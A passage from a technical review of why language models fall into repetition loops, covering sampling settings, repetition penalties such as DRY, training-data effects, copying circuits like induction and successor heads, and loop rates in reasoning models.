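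Removing the cut made locks impossible, but at temperature 0.6 most of the loops that ran to the limit remained. If the chance of escape is tiny, a loop will usually still be running when the answer reaches 3,000 tokens. Raising the temperature to 1 helped more, but it reduced the average share of requested items in Llama's answers from 66.1% to 46.7%. Qwen's share rose from 34.0% to 40.1%. A higher temperature is therefore a useful test for both models but a poor permanent setting, at least for Llama.

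### Why many repetition penalties fail to end a loop

A penalty lowers the loop token's score, but a strong enough loop can continue despite it. Subtracting *d* from a token's logit divides its odds against the other tokens by e*ᵈ*. To lock under top-p 0.9, the loop token needs a probability of 0.9 after the penalty, or odds of 9 to 1. With a penalty of 1, its original odds must therefore be 9 × 2.718, or about 24.5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.961. The threshold rises to 0.985 with a penalty of 2 and 0.9945 with a penalty of 3. These thresholds can be lower if the other tokens have also appeared before and are penalized too.

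A penalty with a fixed maximum therefore only raises the threshold, and repetition may still push the probability past it. A penalty that keeps growing eventually breaks the loop, as long as the model still gives reasonable probability to tokens that have not appeared yet.

A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every token that has already appeared. In Chen and Wang's test, a presence penalty of 1 left 77% to 100% of the repeated texts locked on ten of the eleven models, and 19% on the other, Gemma-2-2B. A frequency penalty subtracts more each time a token appears, so it can grow as the loop continues. But llama.cpp counts only the last 64 tokens by default, which limits how large the penalty can get. With that window, a frequency penalty of 0.5 left 56% to 99% of the texts locked on the same ten models. When the penalty counted tokens over the whole text, none stayed locked, although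 on one model a lock could still form as late as the 86th copy.

Counting over the whole text penalizes the common words and punctuation that a long answer needs to reuse. On structured prompts, even a mild frequency penalty of 0.1 over 4,096 tokens reduced Llama's average share of requested items from 66.1% to 43.3%.

### DRY, and the short loops it leaves alone

DRY, short for Don't Repeat Yourself, penalizes a token only if it would continue an exact copy of earlier text. Its inventor, Philipp Weidmann, released it in 2024, and several programs for running models locally now include it. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, give the full definition. Suppose the last *n* tokens match an earlier passage, and a candidate token is the one that followed that passage. DRY subtracts

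*λb*ⁿ⁻ᵃ

from the candidate's logit if *n* is at least *a*. The usual values are *λ* = 0.8, *b* = 1.75 and *a* = 2. A two-token match costs 0.8, a five-token match costs 4.3, and a ten-token match costs about 70, which is normally enough to rule the token out.

DRY uses sequence breakers to avoid penalizing formatting that has to repeat, such as speaker names in a dialogue. The default breakers are the newline, colon, quotation mark and asterisk. A match can't extend across a breaker, and DRY never penalizes the breakers themselves.

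Chen and Wang found that this exception also limits the penalty on some loops. Suppose a model repeats the JSON record `"name": "Ann"` without end. JSON is a common data format full of quotation marks and colons, which are breakers, so every match ends after a token or two and the penalty doesn't grow with the number of copies. If the longest stretch without a breaker is *g* tokens, the match can reach at most *g* − 1 tokens, which caps the penalty at *λb*ᵍ⁻¹⁻ᵃ.

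They tested this by inserting a colon after every *g* tokens in ordinary sentences. They then took the texts that locked into a loop under top-p 0.9 and checked which ones stayed locked with the DRY repetition penalty.

| Tokens between colons | Largest DRY penalty | Probability that guarantees a lock | Texts still locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 387 of 387 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.973 | 385 of 410 |
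| 6 | 4.3 | 0.9985 | 249 of 407 |
| 8 | 13.1 | 0.9999998 | 1 of 415 |

DRY freed all 2,843 locked texts when the inserted characters were semicolons, which are not breakers. The same limit appeared when the models wrote freely. Across six models, DRY left 199 loops, and in every one the longest stretch without a breaker was seven tokens or fewer. In four of the runs, the number of loops whose longest stretch was five tokens or fewer rose from 70 to 83, possibly because DRY moved some answers from a longer loop into a shorter one.

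Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B looped most often when asked for structured output (JSON, tables, logs, lists and dialogue). With the recommended settings, 21% of Qwen3-4B's structured answers and 16% of Llama-3.1-8B's contained a loop, compared with 0% and 7% of their prose answers. On three other models, the rate for the same structured prompts ranged from 1% to 34%. Someone investigating a loop in a JSON file should compare it with other JSON requests, because a baseline from essays or casual chat would make the loop look much more unusual than it is.

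Chen and Wang propose a count term to close the gap. It counts how many times the same token has already followed the same 24 tokens, ignoring breakers. From the second occurrence onward, the penalty is 0.8 × 3ᶜ⁻², where *c* is the count, so it rises from 0.8 to 64.8 when *c* is 6. Loops can still begin, but the penalty soon grows large enough to stop them. In 1,800 structured answers from five models, adding the count term to DRY reduced the number with loops from 167 to 34, and the number that looped to the limit from 150 to zero. When the count term replaced DRY's match-length penalty, 92 answers had loops, and one of those reached the limit.

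### What a penalty can do to code and data

The most widely available setting is the multiplicative repetition penalty, often called `repetition_penalty`. If a token has already appeared, the penalty divides its logit by a number such as 1.1 or 1.3 when the logit is positive and multiplies it by that number when the logit is negative, which lowers the logit in both cases. But Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, points out that a logit's sign is arbitrary. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the training loss does not depend on where zero falls.

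Suppose a loop token has a logit of 3 and the only other candidate, which has not appeared yet, has a logit of 2. The loop token's probability is 73.1%, and it doesn't change if both logits go up or down by 10. With a repetition penalty of 1.3, those shifts change its probability.

| Constant added to both logits | Loop token before and after the penalty | Rival | Loop token's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
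| 0 | 3 → 2.31 | 2 | 57.6% |
| 10 | 13 → 10 | 12 | 11.9% |
| −10 | −7 → −9.1 | −8 | 25.0% |

Among five real models that Hollows measured, the share of already-used tokens with positive logits ranged from 17% to 95%. He also ran each of five models twice with a penalty of 1.3, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. Between the two runs, 58% to 96% of greedy tokens differed, but none differed with a penalty that subtracts a fixed amount. So a value like 1.3 may work well on one model and be far too strong or too weak on another.

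Repetition penalties harm structured output most because its punctuation has to repeat. Hollows tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by requesting JSON objects that followed 200 real-world specifications. Without a penalty, 97% of the answers were valid, compared with 95.5% at a penalty of 1.1 and 23% at 1.3. In llama.cpp, with its default window of 64 tokens, only 12% were valid at 1.3, because the window concentrates the penalty on the punctuation that has to come next.

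The damage sets in abruptly because a small increase in the penalty lets much less probable tokens overtake the top one. When the top token has appeared before and the runner-up has not, the penalty *θ* reverses their order if the gap between their logits is smaller than *z*(1 − 1/*θ*), where *z* is the top token's logit. The median top logit on this model was 24.8. At a penalty of 1.1, a runner-up can overtake a closing bracket with that logit only if it is within 2.3 points, or at least about a tenth as probable. At 1.3, the limit is 5.7 points, so a token 300 times less probable can overtake the bracket.

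Lazaridis and colleagues saw similar damage in program code. They had the Gemma 4 E4B model write a long Rust program 30 times at each of three penalty settings. All 30 programs passed the researchers' check with no penalty and with a penalty of 1.15. Twenty-two ran to the length limit at 1.3, and at least 20 of those contained invented or broken code. For example, the model wrote `writable!`, which doesn't exist in Rust, instead of `writeln!`, which it had already used. The larger 31B model produced clean code at all three settings. The penalty also distorted E4B's ordinary sentences, turning "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus".

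The repetition penalty is worth ruling out before blaming such output on a damaged model or a tampered prompt, especially because some software turns the penalty on automatically. According to Hollows, Ollama, a program for running models locally, applies a penalty of 1.1 by default.

### Whether DRY is safer

Weidmann and colleagues argue that DRY avoids most of this damage because it leaves nearly all tokens alone. They compared it with other methods on 16,566 answers from three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their main measure was the share of steps at which the chosen token extended a match of at least four tokens with earlier text. That share was 12.4% with no penalty, 8.3% with a multiplicative penalty and 6.5% with DRY. A placebo that penalized random tokens as often as DRY intervened gave 12.1%, so DRY's benefit came from matching repeated text, not just from disturbing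 the probabilities.

Human judges also compared 600 pairs of answers on how well they avoided loops. They preferred DRY 48% of the time and no penalty 7% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. On structured prompts, DRY penalized a token that the format required at 1.2% of steps with breakers and 28.4% without them. Chen and Wang likewise found that removing the breakers eliminated the loops they could detect but cut the share of valid JSON from 31% to 18% on Qwen and from 27% to 11% on Llama.

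Their main measure is limited evidence about endless loops. It counts the same event that DRY penalizes, so DRY is almost certain to improve the result somewhat. The answers also stopped at 256 tokens, and the main comparison used pure sampling, under which no loop can become permanent.

The two papers disagree most clearly about mathematics. Weidmann and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the model answered 92.1% correctly without DRY and 92.0% with it. Chen and Wang also used MATH-500, which contains harder problems, and found losses throughout.

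| Model | Test | Without DRY | With DRY | Count term instead of DRY's length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% | 49.2% |

A model has to copy expressions from one line of a derivation to the next, and DRY penalizes that copying. In one case Qwen correctly derived (*a* + 5)(*b* + 2) and then gave (*a* + 5)(*a* + 2) as its final answer. DRY looked for matches in the last 1,024 tokens in the test on the 70B model and in the last 4,096 in the tests on the smaller ones, which explains part of the disagreement. When Chen and Wang reduced the range to 1,024, Qwen recovered 5 points on MATH-500 but was still 9.2 points below its score without DRY. Model size and problem difficulty may explain the rest. No one has yet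 run the harder test on the larger model, so DRY may lower its score there too.

DRY also suppresses repetition that a user asks for. On tasks such as copying a sentence eight times, the success rate fell from 91% to 12% on Qwen and from 95% to 10% on Llama. When asked to put the same long note in every record of a table or file, the models inserted extra spaces into later copies, and every answer scored zero. The count term on its own recovered about half the lost copying ability.

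### Changing one setting at a time

Someone with access to the programming interface can send the saved context again, keep everything else in the record the same, and change only one setting between batches. A sensible sequence is:

1. Repeat the original settings, to measure how often the loop returns.
2. If the original run used greedy decoding or a low temperature, switch to the developer's recommended values.
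3. Turn off top-p, top-k and min-p while keeping the temperature the same.
4. Raise the temperature to 1 with those cuts still off.
5. Go back to the original settings and turn off any repetition penalty, or add a moderate one if there was none.

Alternating between settings is better than finishing one batch before starting the next, because a hosted service may change during the test. It's also worth confirming that each setting works. Hollows found that a llama.cpp option meant to apply the penalty to the whole context silently turned the penalty off instead. Setting a penalty to an extreme value should visibly damage the text, and if it doesn't, the software is probably ignoring the penalty.

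Restarting the answer from the beginning tests both whether the model enters a loop and whether it can leave. To test only whether it can leave, an investigator can keep the failed answer through the third copy and let the model continue from there under each setting. Chen and Wang computed the average chance that a model with three copies already in the context would follow the loop to the end of the measured text, up to 200 copies. With a top-p of 0.9, the chance was 70% on Qwen3-8B and 0.1% on Gemma-2-9B. With DRY, it was 1.5% or less on all eleven models.

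The two versions of the test can give different results. When Qwen3-4B wrote 500 answers under each setting, the number with loops fell from 78 at the default to 24 with a multiplicative penalty of 1.1 over the last 64 tokens. But in the experiment with texts already repeated many times, the same penalty left 98% of them locked. The penalty probably prevents many loops from forming but can rarely end one that is well established.

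Changing a setting can also turn one kind of failure into another. Lazaridis and colleagues ran two Gemma 4 models on three list prompts, 48 times at each setting, with and without a repetition penalty of 1.15.

| Model | Penalty | Exact loop | List collapse | Still correcting itself at the limit | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26B | none | 17 | 0 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B | 1.15 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 29 |
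| 31B | none | 24 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B | 1.15 | 4 | 9 | 17 | 18 |

On the 26B model, the penalty doubled the number of finished answers. On the 31B model, exact loops almost disappeared, but only two more answers finished because most failures took another form. Counting only exact loops would have made the penalty look more effective on the 31B model than on the 26B model.

Turning off a setting that was active during the original failure gives better evidence of a cause than adding a new remedy. If continuations from the third copy escape the loop only when top-p is off, top-p was keeping the loop going. But DRY can suppress a loop whatever started it, so its success doesn't show whether the loop began with a strange line in a hidden prompt or with an ordinary list.

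If changing the sampling settings barely changes the loop rate, the sampler probably isn't what keeps the loop going, provided that the new settings took effect. If the rate changes a lot, the original settings contributed, but that doesn't mean someone had changed them. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B looped in roughly a fifth and a sixth of structured answers, respectively, with the settings their developers recommend. No sampler test can explain why the model gave the repeated text such a high probability.

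## Tracing the start of a loop to training and to copying inside the model

The high probability of repeated text has two proposed explanations, repetition in the training data and copying mechanisms inside the network. They overlap, because a network learns to copy only if copying helps it predict its training text. Researchers can test the first by changing the text and training again, and the second by switching off parts of a trained network.

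### Repetition in the training text

*A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, 2020) argues that human language itself causes repetition. The argument starts from a simplified model that chooses each word based only on the previous one. Some words follow many others, which gives them a high inflow and makes them easy to return to. For example, if "of", "in" and "and" each lead to "the" with a probability of 0.6, those three words alone give "the" an inflow of 1.8.

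Under greedy decoding, a single return is enough. Every word in the simplified model then has exactly one successor, so text that comes back to "the" has to take the same path again, forever. Random sampling lets it leave by another route. Fu and colleagues measure the overall tendency to repeat as

*R* = Σₖ tr(*B*²ᵏ) / (*ζn*)ᵏ

where *B* is the table of probabilities for moving from each word to each possible next word, without the end-of-text token. The trace, tr, adds up every word's chance of returning to itself after 2*k* steps, which allows for two trips of *k* steps. The average number of different words that can follow a word is *ζn*, and a larger *ζn* makes *R* smaller.

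Fu and colleagues then derived an upper limit on *R* that rises with inflow. A higher limit doesn't prove that *R* itself is higher, so they also ran an experiment in which they merged high-inflow pairs such as "involved in" into single vocabulary entries and trained a model on Wikipedia text. With temperature sampling, 15.6% of its n-grams were repeats, compared with 19.5% for an ordinary model under top-p 0.9. The improvement was modest, and human raters gave the two almost the same score for repetition.

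A larger gap in the theory is that inflow might explain how text first returns to a phrase, but not why it then keeps repeating it. If each word depended only on the previous one, as the theory assumes, the chance of completing another copy would be the same every time. In real models, that chance usually grows with each copy.

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, tested how repetition in training text affects a model's output, using five collections of Wikipedia articles, web pages, legal texts, and two sets of scientific papers. They sorted the text in each collection by its share of repeated 2-grams, cut it into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

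Sorting texts can't isolate the effect of repetition, because the most repetitive texts may also differ in subject and style. So in a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained models on whole collections but randomly hid repeated phrases from the model's attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier words. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen words. The table shows the share of repeated 2-grams when the models wrote 128 tokens with greedy decoding.

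| Training text | Ordinary training | Random words hidden | Repeated phrases hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 47.1% | 38.3% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Legal texts | 51.7% | 38.8% | 10.2% | 2.8% |
| Web pages | 74.0% | 63.4% | 25.2% | 4.5% |

This is strong evidence that learning from repetition causes repetition, at least in small models under greedy decoding. But the repeated phrases were still in the training text. The model couldn't use earlier occurrences to predict what came next, so it got less practice at copying. We would therefore expect the same result if copying mechanisms cause repetition.

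Repetition helps a model predict real text. When Li and colleagues hid repeated phrases, the model became worse at predicting Wikipedia text, and its perplexity rose from 22.0 to 28.3. An article that has named its subject will probably name it again. When the researchers masked earlier mentions of such theme words in an ordinary model, the probability of later mentions dropped noticeably. Masking grammatical repetitions, such as conjunctions, made little difference.

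Li and colleagues also retested the inflow theory. Merging all high-inflow pairs reduced the share of repeated 2-grams from 47.1% to 41.9%. Merging only the pairs that repeated within a text lowered the share to 43.6%, although it affected about a quarter as many words. Merging an equal number of random high-inflow pairs raised it to 52.4%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from removing repetition, and inflow seems to contribute little on its own.

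In Meta's OPT family, repetition fell sharply as model size increased to 6.7 billion parameters and then leveled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated a lot. Further training of Llama 2 on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, cut repeated 2-grams in its output from 47.8% to 15.1%. Training it instead on instruction data built from Wikipedia, which was about twice as repetitive, raised the share to 54.1%. The two datasets differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one with hidden phrases.

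### How a network copies

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which give different weights to earlier tokens and bring information forward from them. It also has a feed-forward network, made up of units called neurons.

An induction head is an attention head that uses an earlier occurrence of the current token to predict what comes next. Suppose the context contains six tokens:

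the cat sat down the cat

A head in an earlier layer has already recorded the previous token at each position, so the position of "sat" carries the information that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", the induction head compares "cat" with these records. The best match is the position of "sat", so the head gives that position the most weight and raises the logit for "sat". If the sampler picks "sat", the process repeats with the new token.

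| Newest token | Earlier match | What followed it | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat (6th) | cat (2nd) | sat | sat (7th) |
| sat (7th) | sat (3rd) | down | down (8th) |
| down (8th) | down (4th) | the | the (9th) |
| the (9th) | the (1st and 5th) | cat, both times | cat (10th) |

After four steps the text reads "the cat sat down the cat sat down the cat", and the same four steps can repeat indefinitely. By the ninth token, two earlier matches support the same next token. This may explain why each copy of a phrase makes another more likely.

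In a real model, other heads and neurons may raise the probability of "slept" or "purred", and one earlier match often isn't enough to outweigh them. A model also needs something like induction for ordinary tasks, such as reusing an unfamiliar surname or a variable name in a program, so a developer can't simply delete the heads responsible.

### Models that learned from the same text

If training text alone determined repetition, models trained on the same text should behave alike. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, by Nicolás Vera Zúñiga, compared 17 existing models by starting each one from 96 random pairs of tokens. From each pair, the model repeatedly added its most probable next token, with only the latest two tokens as context. The paper counted how many runs ended at a fixed point, a token whose most probable successor is itself.

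Eight of the 17 models were "funnels", in which at least 30% of starts ended at a fixed point and at least 30% ended at the same token. The most informative comparison is between Pythia and GPT-Neo, two transformer families trained on the same public text collection, The Pile. Between 37% and 80% of starts reached a fixed point in the four Pythia models, compared with at most 5% in the three GPT-Neo models. In all but the smallest GPT-Neo, the most common final token was the line break. After reaching a line break, Pythia models kept producing line breaks, while GPT-Neo models went on to other tokens.

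So models trained on the same text can differ in whether they get stuck. But Vera Zúñiga says that comparing finished models can't overturn an experiment like that of Li and colleagues, who changed the training and measured the result. Models from different families also differ in their vocabulary, the order of their training data and many other choices, any of which might explain the contrast. Among models trained on The Pile, Pythia was the only funnel family he could test.

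A version of Pythia trained on The Pile with near-duplicates removed gave almost the same result, 43% instead of 46%. But removing them shrank the collection, so the model went through it about one and a half times. That brought back some of the repetition, so this isn't a clean test of the data explanation either.

The measure is also very different from a chatbot writing an answer. With a context of 16 tokens instead of two, fixed points disappeared in four of six models, and as few as nine tokens of preceding text could change a model's category. Vera Zúñiga did not check whether funnels loop more often in ordinary writing.

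The census is consistent with both explanations, and he cites work that connects them. In a 2026 study by Aoyama and Wilcox, the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determined whether induction heads formed. Repetition in the data may therefore create the copying mechanism.

### How a loop starts and what keeps it going

An induction head can only copy text that has already appeared, so it can't fully explain the first copy of a phrase. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, separated the start of a loop from its continuation. They cut 16,000 human-written sentences to their first 50 characters and had Pythia-1.4B continue each one with greedy decoding. About 82% of the continuations repeated themselves. The researchers added no instructions or hidden text, so ordinary sentence openings were enough to produce loops in this model.

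They then made a second prompt for each loop by writing the repeated text twice. Both prompts led to the same output, but the model processed them differently. After the natural opening, it gave the repeated text a high probability from the first copy. With the second prompt, the probability started low and rose quickly around the second copy.

Two attention heads favored the loop both after natural openings and after repetitive prompts. After natural openings, they reached full strength only at the second copy of the phrase, when the context contained enough repetition to imitate. A third head favored the loop only after natural openings, and a fourth only after repetitive prompts. It seems many parts of the network can lead the model into a phrase, and copying heads then help keep the model repeating it.

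Under top-p sampling, loops from repetitive prompts usually kept the same text, while those from natural openings often went on to repeat different text. Such differences are not a sound basis for detecting repetition in a current chatbot's hidden prompt, because the probabilities became similar after a few copies and the experiments used small models without chat training.

### Neurons and features that respond to repetition

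Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become more active once text starts repeating. For each of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters, they collected 1,000 repetitive outputs and compared every neuron's average activity in the 30 tokens before and after repetition began. A small group of neurons increased their activity far more than the rest. The last layer had the most of these neurons, and there was a second concentration in the middle layers.

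Hiraoka and Inui then switched off these neurons in 100 new texts per model, starting where each text had begun to repeat. This reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and worked better than switching off random neurons. They conclude that these neurons account for roughly 30% of the problem.

Raising the neurons' activity had the opposite effect. In one case, Gemma-2B was writing about kitchen sinks when the intervention began. It finished its sentence normally, then copied a sentence it had written before the intervention. The neurons seem to encourage copying of earlier text rather than a general preference for common words. Raising the activity of random neurons also caused repetition in many texts, though less often, so disturbing a network in almost any way may cause loops.

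A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are designed to separate these responses by breaking the network's activity into a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) strengthened individual features in three models and labeled a feature as repetitive if the resulting text scored at least 0.4 on a measure of repeated words.

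In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, strengthening all the repetitive features raised the average repetition score on list questions from 0.25 to 0.66, while strengthening an equal number of other features raised it only to 0.27. Some of this difference is expected, because the researchers chose the repetitive features for having that effect. Switching them off is a better test, and it lowered the score on list questions from 0.25 to 0.18. The score on ordinary factual questions barely changed, from 0.15 to 0.14. The score measures repeated words rather than how often the model loops, so these results don't show how many endless loops switching the features off would prevent.

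Signs of repetition may appear in even earlier layers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics*, compared what each layer added to the network's running result at corresponding points in successive copies of the repeated text. In a loop, these additions should be nearly identical. They found a stable pattern of this kind in early layers. Weakening the parts of the signal most associated with repetition cut loop rates by 57% on average and had little effect on accuracy in ordinary tasks.

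Most of those loops came from attacks, including images and text designed to make a model repeat itself, so an early signal in them doesn't establish that accidental loops begin in the same layers. Results also varied. On one image-reading model, the loop rate fell from 92% to 16% under an image attack but only from 100% to 60% under a text attack.

### Attention that narrows to the latest copies

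In very long answers, some attention heads may give nearly all their weight to the most recent text. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this narrowing sustains loops and that memory-saving software can make the problem worse. While a model writes, the software stores intermediate results for each earlier token in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Some programs limit the cache's size by discarding tokens that have received little attention. During a loop, the repeated text gets the most attention, so these programs may keep it and discard the original question.

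LoopGuard monitors the output for low variety, high compressibility and long runs of very confident predictions. When these signs persist, it removes the repeated text from the cache but keeps the start of the prompt, a sample of older tokens and some recent ones. Xu and colleagues tested it with greedy decoding on two kinds of prompt designed to cause loops. Their test set shares the name LoopBench with Duan and colleagues' unrelated set of reasoning problems.

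| Share of answers that looped | Full cache | Discarding low-attention tokens | LoopGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, data extraction | 100% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, data extraction | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, repeated self-correction | 93.5% | 99.8% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, repeated self-correction | 94.7% | 100% | 2.3% |

These models looped almost every time even when the software discarded nothing, so selective discarding can't be the main cause here. A full cache shouldn't cause loops by itself either, because it stores the same numbers the model would otherwise recompute, apart from rounding. The results are better evidence that removing the repeated text from the context lets a model recover.

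The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain because an answer counted as a loop only if it reached at least 2,480 of the allowed 2,500 tokens and fell below the same thresholds for variety and compressibility that LoopGuard uses to decide when to intervene. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also miss ideas repeated in different words. LoopGuard did not harm answers to a separate set of questions about long documents, scoring 53.6 compared with 50.5 for the full cache.

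### When changing one neuron stops a loop

Lazaridis and colleagues tried to stop the Gemma 4 models from looping by permanently changing a few of their weights. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the next loop token, edited the most promising candidates, and checked whether complete answers still looped. In the smallest model, E2B, switching off the three strongest candidates reduced the number of loops from 13 to 4 in 128 answers, while reversing the effect of one neuron eliminated all 13.

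The researchers had chosen the edit using the same prompts and random seeds, so this result alone doesn't show that they had found a switch for loops. They then tested the edit on new seeds and new prompts, most of which were rewordings of the originals. In the larger 26B model, they edited "experts", blocks of neurons that the model uses only for some tokens.

| Model and edit | Loops in 128 original answers | Loops in 96 new answers |
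|---|---|---|
| E2B, one neuron | 13 → 0 | 6 → 4 |
| E2B, two neurons | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B, three neurons | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 26B, three experts | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |
| 31B, 1,062 neurons | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |

On the new answers, the one-neuron edit stopped five loops and started three others. The number of answers that ended normally fell from 90 to 81. Changing a second neuron prevented more loops, but the share of requested list items that the model included fell from 80% to 70%.

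The evidence is strongest for the E4B edit, which changed only three of the model's 430,080 neurons and outperformed five random edits of the same size, with the model's reasoning mode on or off. In the 26B model, random edits did about as well as the chosen one. When Lazaridis and colleagues repeated their search on other looping answers, the most important layer was never the one they had originally selected. Their method can find useful edits, but it has not identified a single circuit responsible for all loops.

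In the two larger models, preventing exact loops often led to endless self-correction. The 31B model could generate thousands of tokens about the title of one episode of *The Wire*, writing lines such as "I must be hallucinating" and starting over. This is consistent with the model not knowing the title, which an edit against repetition can't fix. Such an edit may stop a loop by acting on a mechanism that sustains it, without resolving the original difficulty.

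### How a model can count without end

Copying alone would turn "Try n = 41: no. Try n = 42: no." into an exact loop. To keep counting, the model has to copy the frame ("Try n =" and ": no.") but increase the number. Research on "successor heads" suggests how it might increase the number.

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that turn one item in an ordered sequence into the next, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". They tested heads on numbers, number words, days, months and letters. They counted a head as a successor head if it favored the correct next item over every other item in the sequence for more than half of the test tokens. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

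In Pythia-1.4B, the successor head relied largely on a number's last digit. The model's internal representations of "2", "32", "172" and "February" shared a feature for the value 2. When the researchers passed this kind of feature through the head, the head gave higher scores to numbers whose last digit was one higher. Given 42, it would raise the scores of several numbers ending in 3, and the network would need other information to select 43.

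A single head can also both increment and copy. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023), the strongest successor head scored 87% on a test of incrementing numerals and 59% on a test of copying them. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested three models with about a billion active parameters, which predicted the next item correctly in 76% to 81% of cases, and found that the candidate heads attended to different places in different models. In two of the models, the leading candidates attended mainly to the newest item, as Gould and colleagues had described. In the third, Pythia 1B, the top candidate gave 91% of its attention to the token before it.

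Together, copying and incrementing could produce a counting sequence. After "Try n =", induction heads raise the probability of the numbers that followed this phrase before, 41 and 42, while successor heads raise the probability of 43. If incrementing has the stronger effect, the count continues. Induction heads then supply ": no. Try n =", and every new item adds another example of "no." being followed by "Try" instead of the end of the answer. If copying determines the number instead, the output becomes an exact loop.

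The same division of labor could explain the numbered list of constellations that ended up repeating "Volans", with the model incrementing the number and copying the name. However, the successor-head experiments described here measured how models predict the next item, not why an answer counts indefinitely. That successor heads may contribute to runaway counting is a reasonable hypothesis, which researchers could test by switching them off during such an answer to see whether the count stops, stays on one number or continues.

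### What further training can repair

Welleck and colleagues proposed unlikelihood training in 2020, on the theory that ordinary training causes repetition because it rewards correct next tokens and never evaluates a whole continuation. Their method still raises the probability of the correct next token, but adds a penalty of −log(1 − *p*) for each incorrect token that has already appeared, where *p* is the model's probability for that token. The penalty is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.1 and 2.3 when *p* is 0.9, so training discourages repeated tokens most strongly when the model gives them a high probability.

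Li and colleagues later compared several training methods using GPT-2, Wikipedia text and greedy decoding. ScaleGrad changes the strength of training updates to favor tokens not yet in the context, while DITTO trains on artificially repeated sentences.

| Training | Repeated 2-grams | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 22.0 |
| DITTO | 44.2% | not reported |
| Unlikelihood, applied to single tokens | 36.8% | 21.9 |
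| ScaleGrad | 12.5% | 24.7 |
| Hiding repeated phrases | 9.8% | 28.3 |
| Human text | 3.6% | – |

Unlikelihood training reduced repetition without making predictions worse, but the output still had about ten times as much repetition as human text. The two methods that reduced repetition most both made predictions worse. DITTO had a small effect here, while its inventors reported a large drop in duplicate sentences, which is a different measure. A model can stop repeating whole sentences and still reuse many pairs of words.

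Li and colleagues argue that these methods work mainly because they discourage learning from repetition. They tested this with a version of ScaleGrad limited to repeated words, which lowered the share of repeated 2-grams to 17.5%. Applying the method to an equal number of randomly chosen context words lowered it to 23.0%. Repetition clearly matters, but the random version achieved more than half of that reduction, so other effects of the method must matter too.

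Antidoom, a more recent method from Liquid AI, targets the point where a loop begins. Developers collect looping answers, find that point in each, and train the model to prefer other tokens there. An early version of the retrained Qwen3.5-4B stopped producing detectable loops in tests by Lazaridis and colleagues, and it kept its scores on seven tests of general ability. Of its 400 answers, 189 ended normally, compared with 95 before training. But when training continued through all 20,000 examples, some loops returned and scores on six of the seven tests dropped sharply.

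The same procedure gave no net benefit on Gemma 4 E4B, where 18 of 96 new answers looped before training and 18 looped after. This may be because it generated only 2,080 training examples for that model, about a tenth as many as for Qwen. The three-neuron edit, which required no training, reduced the same 18 loops to 2.

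## Checking loops in long reasoning and in agents

Better instruction data had made loops less common, but they became common again in models that reason at length. Pipis and colleagues found that the ordinary chat version of Phi-4 and one of the Qwen chat models hardly looped, even under greedy decoding, while the reasoning models from the same families looped often.

The probable cause is the restating, rechecking and backtracking in the text used to teach a model to reason. Pipis and colleagues call these steps cyclic actions, because they return the reasoning to a point it has already reached. A careful solution needs some of them, but a model can easily write one at almost any point in any problem, and it may then face the same choice again a few sentences later.

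### How often reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues gave nine reasoning models the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. For each model and problem, they sampled 20 answers at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty. All nine models looped at low temperatures, and they generally looped less as the temperature rose.

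| Model | Answers that looped at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| Qwen-7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| Qwen-32B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B, distilled from QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B, distilled from QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
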